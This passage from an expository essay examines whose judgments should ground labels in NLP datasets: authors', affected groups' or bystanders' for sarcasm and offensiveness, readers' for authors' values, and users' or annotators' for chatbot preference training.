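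Keeping every reader's answer doesn't solve this problem either. If 60 percent of readers think Paul Chambers was joking about the airport, the chance that he was joking could still be higher or lower than 60 percent. To estimate that chance from their answers, we would need to know how often such readers are right about such authors.

Perspectivist datasets mostly record readers' perspectives. GoEmotions keeps every annotator's view of what the writer expressed, but not the writer's own view. Of the four datasets in the 2025 competition, only the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus includes ratings by the people who produced the texts, but the programs had to predict the observers' ratings. Counting the author as one more voter would change little, because five readers who miss a joke would outvote the author, who knows it was a joke.

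## Who decides whether a text is offensive?

An author may know best whether a remark was a joke, but not whether it was offensive. Someone who says their post offended nobody is making a claim about other people, who may know better. But readers also disagree about offense, and the labels in most datasets come from crowdworkers, who are often not the people a text is about.

### What toxicity labels ask

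One of the best-known definitions of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a part of Google whose Perspective software scores comments from 0 to 1. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The author's aim doesn't matter under this definition, so even well-meant advice can be toxic if its tone drives people away.

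Annotators can't see whether a comment makes anyone leave a discussion, so they have to predict it, and small changes in the question's wording affect whose reaction they predict. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses one prompt for language models about whether a comment would make "you" leave a discussion and another about whether it would make "people" leave. A thick-skinned annotator could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A language model isn't taking part in the discussion, so it can only guess how people would react.

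Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective's scores to test their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers still give its definition to newer models.

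Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) argued in *Critical Perspectives* that the problem with Perspective was that its scores reflected the majority opinion of random annotators. They wrote 250 sentences to expose its weaknesses. Perspective rated all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic, but gave only 0.23 to a remark telling someone that they would probably look "even better" with their dress off, which the researchers scored at 0.85. These results don't show how often Perspective made mistakes on ordinary comments, because the researchers had picked many of the sentences for their misleadingly low scores. The results also don't show that majority voting was to blame, because the researchers acknowledge that they had not checked whether most people would find the offensive sentences harmless.

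Other definitions do mention intent. *Jagged Judges* (2026) instructs AI judges to evaluate "the intent and likely effect of the statement", but a judge also needs to know which counts for more when the two conflict. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) tried a stricter rule that a text is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly directed at someone else. On 400 tweets, two annotators using this rule agreed with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for two others who simply judged whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. However, only the pair using the rule had been trained in it.

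Hou calls the second condition "direction of intent", but annotators judge it from features such as pronouns and names, which show whom a text is about, not what its author wanted. Annotators who follow the rule correctly label swearing at one's own bad luck as not offensive, but they also give that label to attacks that only imply their target. Some of the improved agreement may therefore come from annotators missing the same insults.

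### Annotators' beliefs and backgrounds

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied how labels depend on the person giving them. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swear words that did not refer to any group, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants then answered questions about themselves and their beliefs. The table shows correlations between these answers and the ratings, with a dash where Sap and colleagues found no significant link:

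| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts, offensive | Anti-Black posts, racist | African American English, racist | Swearing, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More racist beliefs | -0.51 | -0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | -0.39 | -0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | -0.37 | -0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | -0.21 | -0.24 | – | 0.25 |

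Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the belief. Racist beliefs are therefore associated with about 26 percent of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 percent in how racist they found the posts in African American English. The figure of 0.08 for conservative politics narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

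The strongest correlations are partly expected, given the choice of posts. One anti-Black post claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and the scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive. This matters for annotation because a project that doesn't know its annotators' beliefs may be asking people whether posts they agree with are offensive.

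Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, came closer to ordinary annotation. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was especially large for posts with a form of the N-word that many Black speakers use among themselves.

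*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites an earlier experiment led by Sap in which annotators were less likely to call a text in African American English offensive after learning that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Some of the bias against the dialect therefore comes from missing information rather than fixed attitudes, and a project can give annotators that information.

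Software can learn the same bias. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which Perspective tended to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English, and was more likely to rate drag queens' harmless tweets as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators with more racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and it could also arise if the others rated nearly all of the posts as very racist, because their ratings would then vary too little for a strong correlation.

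### Asking the people a text targets

If offense is an effect on people, the natural people to ask are those affected, and they sometimes notice more of it than others do. In a survey of 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic if they were LGBTQ+, were young adults or had experienced harassment.

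Goyal and colleagues found much smaller differences. They formed three groups of American annotators: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control group whose members were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments on news articles, two-thirds of which mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. The table shows the control group's odds of applying a label divided by each other group's odds, so a number below 1 means that the control group applied it less readily:

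| Label | Control compared with African American group | Control compared with LGBTQ group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Attack on identity | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

An odds ratio of 0.96 means that if the LGBTQ group called 10 percent of comments toxic, the control group would call about 9.6 percent toxic. The groups differed most on threats, but rarely by much on any one comment.

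Groups with similar totals can still disagree about particular comments. On the four-point toxicity scale, the control group's average rating differed from the African American group's by at least one point for 12.4 percent of comments, and from the LGBTQ group's for 12.5 percent. The control group's average was higher for some of these comments and lower for others. With only five ratings per group, some gaps this large would occur by chance even between groups of similar people.

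Goyal and colleagues found that 71 percent of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those whose average ratings matched exactly. They take this as support for using annotators from the groups concerned. But about 67 percent of all the comments mentioned an identity, so 71 percent is only slightly above the overall rate. The rate for exact matches may be low because they include bland comments that everybody rated "not toxic".

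The hiring process may also have made the groups more alike. Candidates took a test on what counts as toxic that explained their mistakes, and the recruiting company chose the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups, but it still favored people who already shared the researchers' definition.

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons to ask members of the targeted group. Its members are the people the text would harm, and they probably know most about such harm. The first reason gives them a right to a say even if they are no better than others at spotting insults. The second concerns accuracy, so it would also favor outsiders who know a community well. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of tweets about gangs in which experts familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than other annotators.

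A majority vote gives little weight to a group's judgments if the group is small. About 13 percent of participants in Sap and colleagues' first study were Black. If a project drew five annotators at random from such a pool for each text, about half of the texts would have no Black annotator (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and fewer than 2 percent would have a majority of Black annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues built a system to estimate what the missing annotators would have said:

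1. One model reads a text and names the groups it may harm.
2. Another predicts how offensive individual annotators would find the text, from 0 to 4, using their demographic details and their answers to questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem.
3. The system selects annotators who belong to the groups named in the first step and uses their predicted ratings.

The researchers tested the system on ratings by members of the targeted groups. Its average error in predicting a group's mean rating was 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 4. This is lower than the 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators, but still large. The system can also make mistakes in its first step, identifying the targeted groups. On 100 texts that the researchers checked, it named exactly the right groups for 58 percent and at least partly the right ones for 81 percent.

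Predicting a group's ratings more accurately doesn't show that the majority is wrong when it disagrees with the group. That conclusion depends on the argument about who should have a say. Fleisig and colleagues also warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion, and describe their system as an aid to recruiting real people, not a replacement for them. But recruitment has limits, because in some countries it may be dangerous for members of a persecuted group to identify themselves.

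Another option is to group annotators by how they label instead of who they are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models trained on labels from clusters of annotators who tend to agree did better than models trained on majority votes. This avoids asking annotators about their race or sexuality, but a cluster of like-minded annotators may not include anyone the text could hurt.

### How rarely datasets cover intent

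Definitions based on readers' reactions fit poorly with many platforms' rules, which often refer to the author's intent. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024), in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, reviewed 42 English datasets of online abuse to see whether annotators had enough information to judge intent. The instructions mentioned intent for 20 datasets, annotators saw some context for 15, and they had to identify the target for 14. Only three datasets met all three conditions.

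Wang and colleagues' table of datasets also shows how much context annotators had when a dataset mentioned intent. In 12 of those 20 datasets they had none, in three they had only information about the post or its author, and in five they had the surrounding conversation. Annotators who are asked about intent without context may guess from the wording. Software trained on short texts has the same difficulty. One such program, ToxicBert, labeled "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat, much as two courts did with Paul Chambers's tweet about the airport.

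If the instructions don't cover intent, annotators may decide for themselves whether it matters. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) includes written descriptions of groups of annotators, and one description lists a "focus on intent rather than impact". When an annotator from that group disagrees with one who cares mainly about impact, the two may have understood the text the same way but answered different questions about it.

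### Four cases

Nobody has measured how all three parties would label the following cases, but their likely answers differ in instructive ways:

| Case | Author | Affected party | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur that the author has reclaimed | Not offensive | Usually not offensive, though some may dislike the word | Offensive |
| A quotation used to condemn | Not offensive | Not offensive if they see the point, but possibly still painful | Offensive if they miss the point |
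| A hostile "joke" | Just a joke | Offensive | Divided |
| A coded insult | Not offensive, unless they are candid | Offensive | Not offensive |

The first case comes from the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*. The Board, which Meta funds but does not control, reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2024 a drag performer described themselves with a variant of a slur for gay men in the caption of an Instagram video. Meta removed the post. The performer explained that queer people use the word all the time and that they were proud of it, and Meta restored the post after the Board raised the case. The author belongs to the group that the slur usually targets, so the author and the affected party are likely to agree about whether the post is offensive, while a bystander who reacts to the word alone will disagree with both.

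The second case is a meme about the Armenian genocide. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) describes a cartoon character with a Turkish flag for a face looking at two buttons. One says that the genocide is a lie, and the other says that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. Facebook removed the meme as hate speech. The Board overturned the decision and, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, read the meme as satire of the Turkish government's contradictory denials. The satire depends on the contradiction, since nobody can deserve something that never happened. A bystander who reads the buttons separately sees two hateful statements about Armenians.

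The affected party is less obvious. The quoted words insult Armenians, but the satire targets the Turkish government, and some Turkish readers might take offense at the use of their flag. Giving affected parties a say can settle the case only after someone decides which group's offense counts. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have trouble with texts that set groups against each other.

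The third case is one of the anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' first study: "Going to Africa. Hope I don't get AIDS. Just kidding. I'm white!" The words could express contempt or mock people who think this way. Even an author who meant them with contempt could truthfully label the post a joke. Many Africans would find it offensive whatever the author called it, and some bystanders would excuse it because it says "just kidding".

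Some antisemites put three pairs of parentheses around a person's name to mark them as Jewish. A bystander who doesn't know the code sees only odd punctuation, while the author understands the insult but has good reason to deny it. Goyal and colleagues note that a phrase may seem harmless to people outside a group while its members know it is toxic, and that the reverse also happens.

In all four cases, a well-informed member of the affected group would probably give a more defensible label than a typical bystander. But they would often reach that label by working out what the author meant, because that is how they would tell the drag performer's caption from an attack that used the same word.

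### Should the author's intention count?

A child who repeats a slur without knowing what it means is less to blame than a classmate who uses it to humiliate someone. But this difference in intention may be a reason to vary the penalty, not the label. A platform can remove both posts and punish only the classmate. Meta does something similar for first violations of its less severe rules. Users can avoid a penalty by completing a short educational exercise, which spares those who made an honest mistake without requiring Meta to determine what anyone meant. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, nearly 3 million users began the exercise in three months, and more than 80 percent of them finished it.

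A second argument is that judging words without considering intention suppresses satire, criticism and the speech of minorities. The Board has warned that removing slurs without regard to exceptions particularly affects marginalized groups. One reply is that readers don't need the author's private intention to avoid these mistakes. They could recognize the meme as satire if they knew the format, and the caption as self-description if they knew who had written it. The author's explanation is useful when readers lack this information, as when they did not know who had written Defoe's pamphlet. But satire that nobody recognizes may do the same damage as a sincere attack.

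The main argument on the other side is that harm occurs whatever the author meant. Someone who comes across a slur may leave the discussion without waiting for an explanation, and a label based on intention would then miss the effect that Jigsaw's definition describes. But the effect often depends on what people think the author intended. In a decision about posts in Arabic, the Oversight Board wrote that slurs can intimidate and upset people, particularly when the author means to offend or when nothing in the context suggests otherwise. The Board did not think that people's dignity required removing a slur when the context makes clear that the author is condemning or reclaiming it. On this view, harm depends on the intention that readers can see.

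Authors can also choose their words so that their intentions are easy to deny, and a rule that excused every joke would reward people for adding "just kidding". But courts often have to decide what someone meant, and they look at what the person knew and did rather than simply accepting the defendant's word. Annotators could do the same, provided they see the author's earlier behavior and the rest of the conversation.

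Wang and colleagues also note that a post may involve several people's intentions. One person might make a hateful video, another share it in agreement, and a third share it as a warning. A single label for the video cannot record all three intentions, so researchers who want to record intent have to label each act of posting.

### A court that asked two questions

The US Supreme Court treated effect and intention separately in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). A jury had convicted Counterman over online messages he sent to a musician, Coles Whalen, and he was sentenced to 54 months in prison. According to the U.S. Courts website, the trial court had asked only whether reasonable people would perceive the messages as threats. The Supreme Court vacated the conviction.

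The Court agreed with the trial court that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, not on the author's state of mind. But it held that the Constitution's protection of free speech also requires the prosecution to prove that the author was reckless. This means showing that the author "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view the messages as threatening violence (quoted in the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)*). Recklessness is easier to prove than an intention to frighten someone.

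According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the Court accepted that this would make some threats harder to prosecute. It wanted to keep people from withholding lawful speech for fear of being misunderstood.

An annotation project could copy this division by recording two labels. Readers would say whether a message was threatening, and the author would say whether they had realized that someone might take it that way. The second question is more specific than "Did you mean it?", and answering "no" is not a complete defense if other evidence shows that the author knew the risk. But a truthful "no" can excuse people who misjudged their readers, as the senders of sarcastic e-mails did in Kruger and colleagues' experiments. Chambers could have used this defense if he had expected everyone who saw his tweet to take it as a joke.

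### How the Oversight Board treats intent

The Oversight Board also considers both the words and the author, but it usually looks for intent in the post itself. Meta's rules forbid slurs in most contexts but allow them when people use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" or quote them to condemn hatred. The decision about Arabic words concerned an Instagram account devoted to queer life in Arab culture that had posted pictures of words people use against effeminate men, with a caption explaining what each picture showed. Three moderators judged that the post broke the rules. The Board disagreed and noted that authors don't have to state their intention if the context makes it clear.

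This test resembles Levinson's theory that a text means what an informed audience would take its author to have intended. It protects people who never thought to explain themselves, and it does not excuse someone just for claiming a good intention. It depends on moderators who know the language and the community, and the three moderators' unanimous mistake suggests that such moderators can be hard to find.

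Meta has kept making such mistakes. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more posts that Meta wrongly removed and then restored after the Oversight Board raised them. They include a podcast clip in which a drag queen in Greece uses a slur for themselves, and a video from India about a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a word that people also use to insult Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. In another 2026 case, about a Brazilian word for lesbians, the Board criticized Meta's "repeated errors" with reclaimed slurs. These cases don't show how common such errors are, because the Board reviews only a tiny share of appeals.

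After the case about the Armenian genocide meme, Meta began letting people add an explanation when they appeal against a removal, first on Facebook in August 2023 and then on Instagram that November. In its annual report, the Board credits this feature with limiting the wrongful removal of satire. Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, but that number doesn't show how often an explanation changed the outcome. Like other explanations that authors give after a complaint, these are weak evidence by themselves.

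### Hardly anyone asks the author

Studies that ask authors whether their own texts are offensive seem to be very rare, even among those from 2025 and 2026. Newer datasets still mostly collect readers' judgments, but in more detail. In *ToxiREX* (2026), for example, annotators say whether a comment might come across as toxic, whether only its wording makes it so, and what it implies about whom. Their answers could distinguish swearing from a coded insult, at least if the annotators know the code, but they cannot show whether the writer wanted to hurt anyone or knew that the comment might.

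A useful study would ask authors those two questions anonymously, before anyone had complained, and then ask members of the affected group how they reacted to the same texts. It could show how often people cause offense without expecting to, which neither readers' labels nor appeals can show.

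## Can readers tell what an author believes and values?

Beliefs and values are private states, like emotions, but they usually last much longer. To judge an author's values from a post, a reader therefore has to work out both what the post conveys and whether the author would show the same values elsewhere.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Much of the research on values in texts uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations, and that people rank differently. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) sort his ten basic values into four groups:

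| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint under social norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) |

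Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as conformity and tradition, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values. It splits power, for example, into dominance over people, control of resources and protection of one's public image.

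Researchers usually measure a person's values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people with different goals, such as being wealthy, and rate how much each person resembles them from 1 to 6. A short version has 21 portraits covering ten values, and a longer one has 57 covering 19 values, with three portraits for each. Most people consider many of these values important, so researchers look at which ones a person considers most important. According to *On being better than average in values*, these priorities probably affect behavior more than the importance of any single value does. The questionnaire provides a self-reported label for the author, not for anything the author has written.

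### Do readers see their own values in a post?

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, tested whether readers agree about the values in a post. They collected 5,211 posts from users' feeds on X (formerly Twitter) and had 1,079 Americans rate 30 each. After some training and a short test, the readers rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values.

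On average, one reader's ratings of a post correlated only 0.20 with another reader's and 0.26 with the consensus of the others. Correlation is a severe measure here, because two readers who each find one value in a post but choose different ones get a slightly negative correlation, even if the two values are neighbors on the circle. The measure also leaves out pairs who agree perfectly that a post expresses no value, because no correlation can be calculated for them. Still, the ratings themselves also differed, by an average of 1.1 points between one reader and the others.

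Many of the disagreements seem reasonable. In one post, a football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader saw caring and dependability in it, because "it's important to thank those who inspire us". Another saw achievement, because the story was about the player's success.

For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value predicted how much of it they saw in posts. These included achievement, dominance, stimulation and both kinds of security, but none of the values about caring for others. The researchers assigned posts at random, so readers with different values should have seen similar posts, and this pattern must come from the readers. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

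Projection is the most natural explanation, but readers who care about achievement may also be better at noticing it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know what the authors meant. Achievement-minded readers were projecting if they saw achievement where the author intended none, but were better readers if they noticed intended achievement that others missed. Epstein and colleagues compared readers only with other readers, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

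The same limit applies to their software. After learning each reader's habits from 25 extra ratings, a program predicted that reader's other ratings with a correlation of 0.33, better than the consensus of other readers did. This could help a platform show people posts they will associate with their own values. But if a reader's ratings reflect projection, the program's predictions will too.

Readers agree more when the task is easier. Chetvergov and colleagues had two people choose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and the two agreed on 62 percent of them (kappa 0.58). The best of 21 language models matched the reference label for 86 percent of the texts, but those labels came from two other language models, and the researchers had kept only texts on which those two models agreed. The result shows that newer models can name the value in a fairly clear text much as other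 models do, but it doesn't show that the author holds that value.

### Opinions in tweets and in surveys

Political opinions allow a more direct test, because people can state them in a survey. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) used a repeated US survey from 2020 and early 2021 in which some respondents gave their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people. They judged whether each author was for, against or neutral toward Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks or COVID-19 vaccines, then compared their labels with the survey answers. They left out tweets if either of a tweet's two annotators had no confidence in the label.

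When the annotators judged that someone was for Trump, or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, that person's survey answer agreed more than 90 percent of the time, excluding neutral answers. But about 30 percent of the people they judged to be for masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer, and about 25 percent of those they judged to be against Trump had supported him. This error rate for vaccines would probably be lower among ordinary users, because the researchers tried to sample each side equally even though three times as many respondents were for vaccines as against them.

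The annotators identified almost none of the neutral authors. On vaccines, 44 percent of survey respondents were neutral. However, the survey's neutral category included people who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, while the annotators mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no clue to the author's opinion.

Some of the mismatches were probably readers' errors. Parents who tweeted that homeschooling was exhausting might still support lockdowns, and a reader can't tell from the complaint whether they do. When neither annotator was very confident about a lockdown tweet, they often disagreed with each other too (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40).

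The tweets were also selective. Most of the survey answers about masks came from May and June 2020, but most of the tweets came later, once masks had become a partisan issue. In many vaccine tweets, people announced that they had just had the injection. Some of them had earlier said in the survey that they were very unlikely to get it. They had changed their minds, so both labels could have been right at the time. People may also keep quiet about opinions that are unpopular on a platform. Twitter's users leaned left, and where the labels differed, authors consistently looked more liberal in their tweets than in their survey answers.

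But changes of mind don't fully explain the mismatch. Two survey answers from the same person matched much more often than a tweet's label and a survey answer that were equally far apart in time. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. Labeling a tweet measures the attitude a reader perceives in a public statement, while a survey measures the attitude respondents perceive in themselves when a researcher asks about it.

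This is plausible, but a steady rate of misreading would produce the same pattern. So would respondents who entered someone else's Twitter handle, which the researchers could not rule out. A better test would ask authors both what opinion a tweet expressed and what they really thought when they wrote it, much as Bagdon and colleagues did for emotions.

### Does more text help?

Readers should be able to judge an author's values better when they have more of the author's writing. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, writing about 160 messages each. A language model then read the messages and predicted each person's answers to the 57-item questionnaire. Its scores for the 19 values correlated with people's own at about 0.58. The model's scores were identical to people's own 30 percent of the time and within one point 64 percent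 of the time. Random guesses would be identical 17 percent of the time and within one point at most half the time.

The correlation may partly reflect what most people have in common. If nearly everyone rates caring above dominance, a model could do fairly well by giving everyone the same profile.

Participants also compared a chart of their own answers with a chart of the model's, without knowing which was which. Three-quarters thought their own answers represented them better. One of them explained that she had shown the chatbot only small parts of herself. Among those who preferred the model's chart, one realized they had misread some survey questions, and another blamed a Korean habit of choosing answers in the middle of the scale. Self-reports are therefore a reasonable standard for judging the model, but they contain errors too.

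Knowing the author personally may not be enough either. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by others who know them, across 30 traits in four countries. The two sets of ratings agreed least on the trait called "values", with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.56 for assertiveness. This trait is openness to questioning one's values, and is not one of Schwartz's ten values. But the result fits Vazire's prediction that people know their own inner states better than others do.

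Combining texts by many authors doesn't solve the problem. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained software to find Schwartz's values in Reddit posts, applied it to forums for 32 countries, and compared the results with questionnaires from the same countries. The average correlation was -0.03, perhaps partly because Reddit users are not typical of their countries.

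The tradition score seemed to work better within the United States, where it was higher in the forums of conservative (0.55) and religious (0.63) states. However, it measured how much posts were about tradition, whether or not they approved of it. Reddit's atheism forum had one of the highest scores, although its posts were mostly critical of tradition.

### Different values for different people

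Even a long chat history can give a misleading picture of a person's values if it covers only one relationship. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had 18 people upload a total of 79 chat histories, each with a different person or group. A language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation. Using only these ratings, a program correctly identified which relationship a new conversation came from 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent by chance.

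The values people expressed therefore varied between relationships. But the program assigned most conversations to the wrong relationship, so a single conversation is weak evidence even of how someone usually behaves with that friend or colleague.

The participants' own impressions broadly supported the ratings. Before seeing any results, they answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement toward one contact than another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found, so agreement would probably be lower for smaller ones.

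Some of the differences came from people's roles. One participant's messages expressed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Other differences came from the topic. Another participant's messages to a group that competes to finish video games quickly were high in achievement because the group talked about achievement. A third participant said he valued achievement far more than his conversations showed.

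Koo and colleagues argue that none of these profiles is more authentic than the others, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat expressed values as a noisy measure of an underlying trait. That makes sense for their purpose of helping people reflect on how they come across. Texts can still be evidence of an author's lasting values, but one text is weak evidence, so someone who wants to know those values would need many texts, written to different people and on different subjects.

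### What people value and what they think others expect

An author may also express a value because other people expect it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset that separates personal values from perceived norms. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose realistic questions on subjects such as family or work. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered for their answer and then wrote the answer.

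Participants did this both from their own perspective and from their community's, describing what they believed it broadly accepts or expects, even if they disagreed. The two sets of values were similar but not the same, so a text that follows a community's norms can come from someone who doesn't share them.

The participants also completed the 21-item questionnaire. When two values were relevant to a question, the questionnaire correctly predicted which one the person would rank higher only about 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The measurements were rough, since the questionnaire has about two portraits per value and a language model had to translate people's rankings into Schwartz's terms. But priorities also changed with the subject. People ranked conformity above self-direction on questions about law and social justice, but far below it on questions about personal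 life choices. If general priorities predict so little about a particular answer, a reader can't infer much about them from one answer.

A reader who knows only someone's opinion can't tell which value is behind it. Two participants agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, and the one from China about public safety and social order.

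Yao and colleagues also had language models simulate members of each community. In nearly all cases, the simulated values were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to participants' own values. A model that guesses an author's values may therefore attribute to the author the values that community members think are expected of them.

People can be wrong about those norms too. *Strangers in a Strange Land* (Sanderson, Prentice and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which British people thought their compatriots cared less about others and more about themselves than those compatriots reported. Some of this gap may be due to people exaggerating their own kindness. Still, participants who describe what "people here" expect are judging other people from the outside, even when they belong to the community.

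### Expressed, held and expected values

Suppose a man writes in a family chat, "Of course I'll be home for New Year. Family comes first." A label that says "tradition" could refer to any of three things:

| Target | Question | Whom to ask | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the text expresses | What does this message present as important? | Readers, or the author for what he meant to convey | Readers may see their own values in it |
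| Values the author holds | What matters most to him in general? | The author, in a questionnaire about his life as a whole | He may describe the person he would like to be |
| Values his community expects | What do his relatives think he should care about? | The relatives | An outsider may rely on a stereotype |

The answers can differ without anyone being wrong. The message expresses tradition, and his relatives may expect that of him. But he may value independence more and be writing mainly to please his mother. If annotators see only the message and the question "What does the author value?", they can label what the message expresses, but they have to guess what he values and what his relatives expect. A model trained on their answers would learn to treat what people say to their families as what they believe.

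## Whose labels should an AI system learn human values from?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments often involve values, such as whether a kind answer is better than a blunt one. They can come from the user who made the request or from a paid annotator who reads strangers' requests, and the two may choose different answers.

### From a choice to a chatbot

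Suppose someone types, "Write a message telling my sister I'm not coming to her wedding." Training on preferences then works as follows:

1. The chatbot receives the request.
2. It writes two responses, for example a long apology and a short, plain message.
3. Someone chooses the better one.
4. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a score.
5. The chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely.

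Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the formula that most reward models use to connect scores with choices:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the apology scores 2 and the plain message scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the apology 73 percent of the time. If choosers split evenly, the two responses get the same score. A chatbot trained to get high scores will lean toward apologies for everyone, including the 27 percent who would have chosen the plain message. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on the choices, without a reward model.

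Users know what they meant by a request. For example, a user who asks for an apology message to their sister may have already apologized by phone and want only two sentences to confirm it. A hired annotator without this background has to guess what the user wants. A user's choice between responses is therefore indirect evidence of the request's intended meaning, while an annotator's choice depends on its perceived meaning.

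### What outsiders miss

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, compared chatbot users' ratings of their conversations with outsiders' ratings. Each user played a person in an assigned emotional situation and talked with four chatbots. Crowdworkers later read and rated the same conversations. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the users' ratings, and the crowdworkers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.11).

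When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the correlation rose to 0.97. Outsiders could therefore tell roughly how much users liked each chatbot overall, but not which conversations had gone well. GPT-4, an older language model, did better than the crowdworkers on individual conversations, with a correlation of 0.58. It saw only the same text, so some of the crowdworkers' error must have come from inconsistent or careless reading rather than missing information. But users who are acting out a situation have no needs of their own, so outsiders might do worse with real users, who have more that the text doesn't reveal.

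Search engines offer a test case in which the people searching have real needs. Developers use relevance labels to record whether a web page is useful for a particular search. A person who types a company's name may want its home page, and a labeler who doesn't realize this will rate other pages about the company just as highly. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, point out that collecting more labels from people who share this misunderstanding won't correct it.

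At Microsoft's search engine Bing, they used labels from the searchers themselves as ground truth. Employees and contractors labeled results in the course of their normal searches, and members of the public sent feedback. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, which the researchers used to test other labelers:

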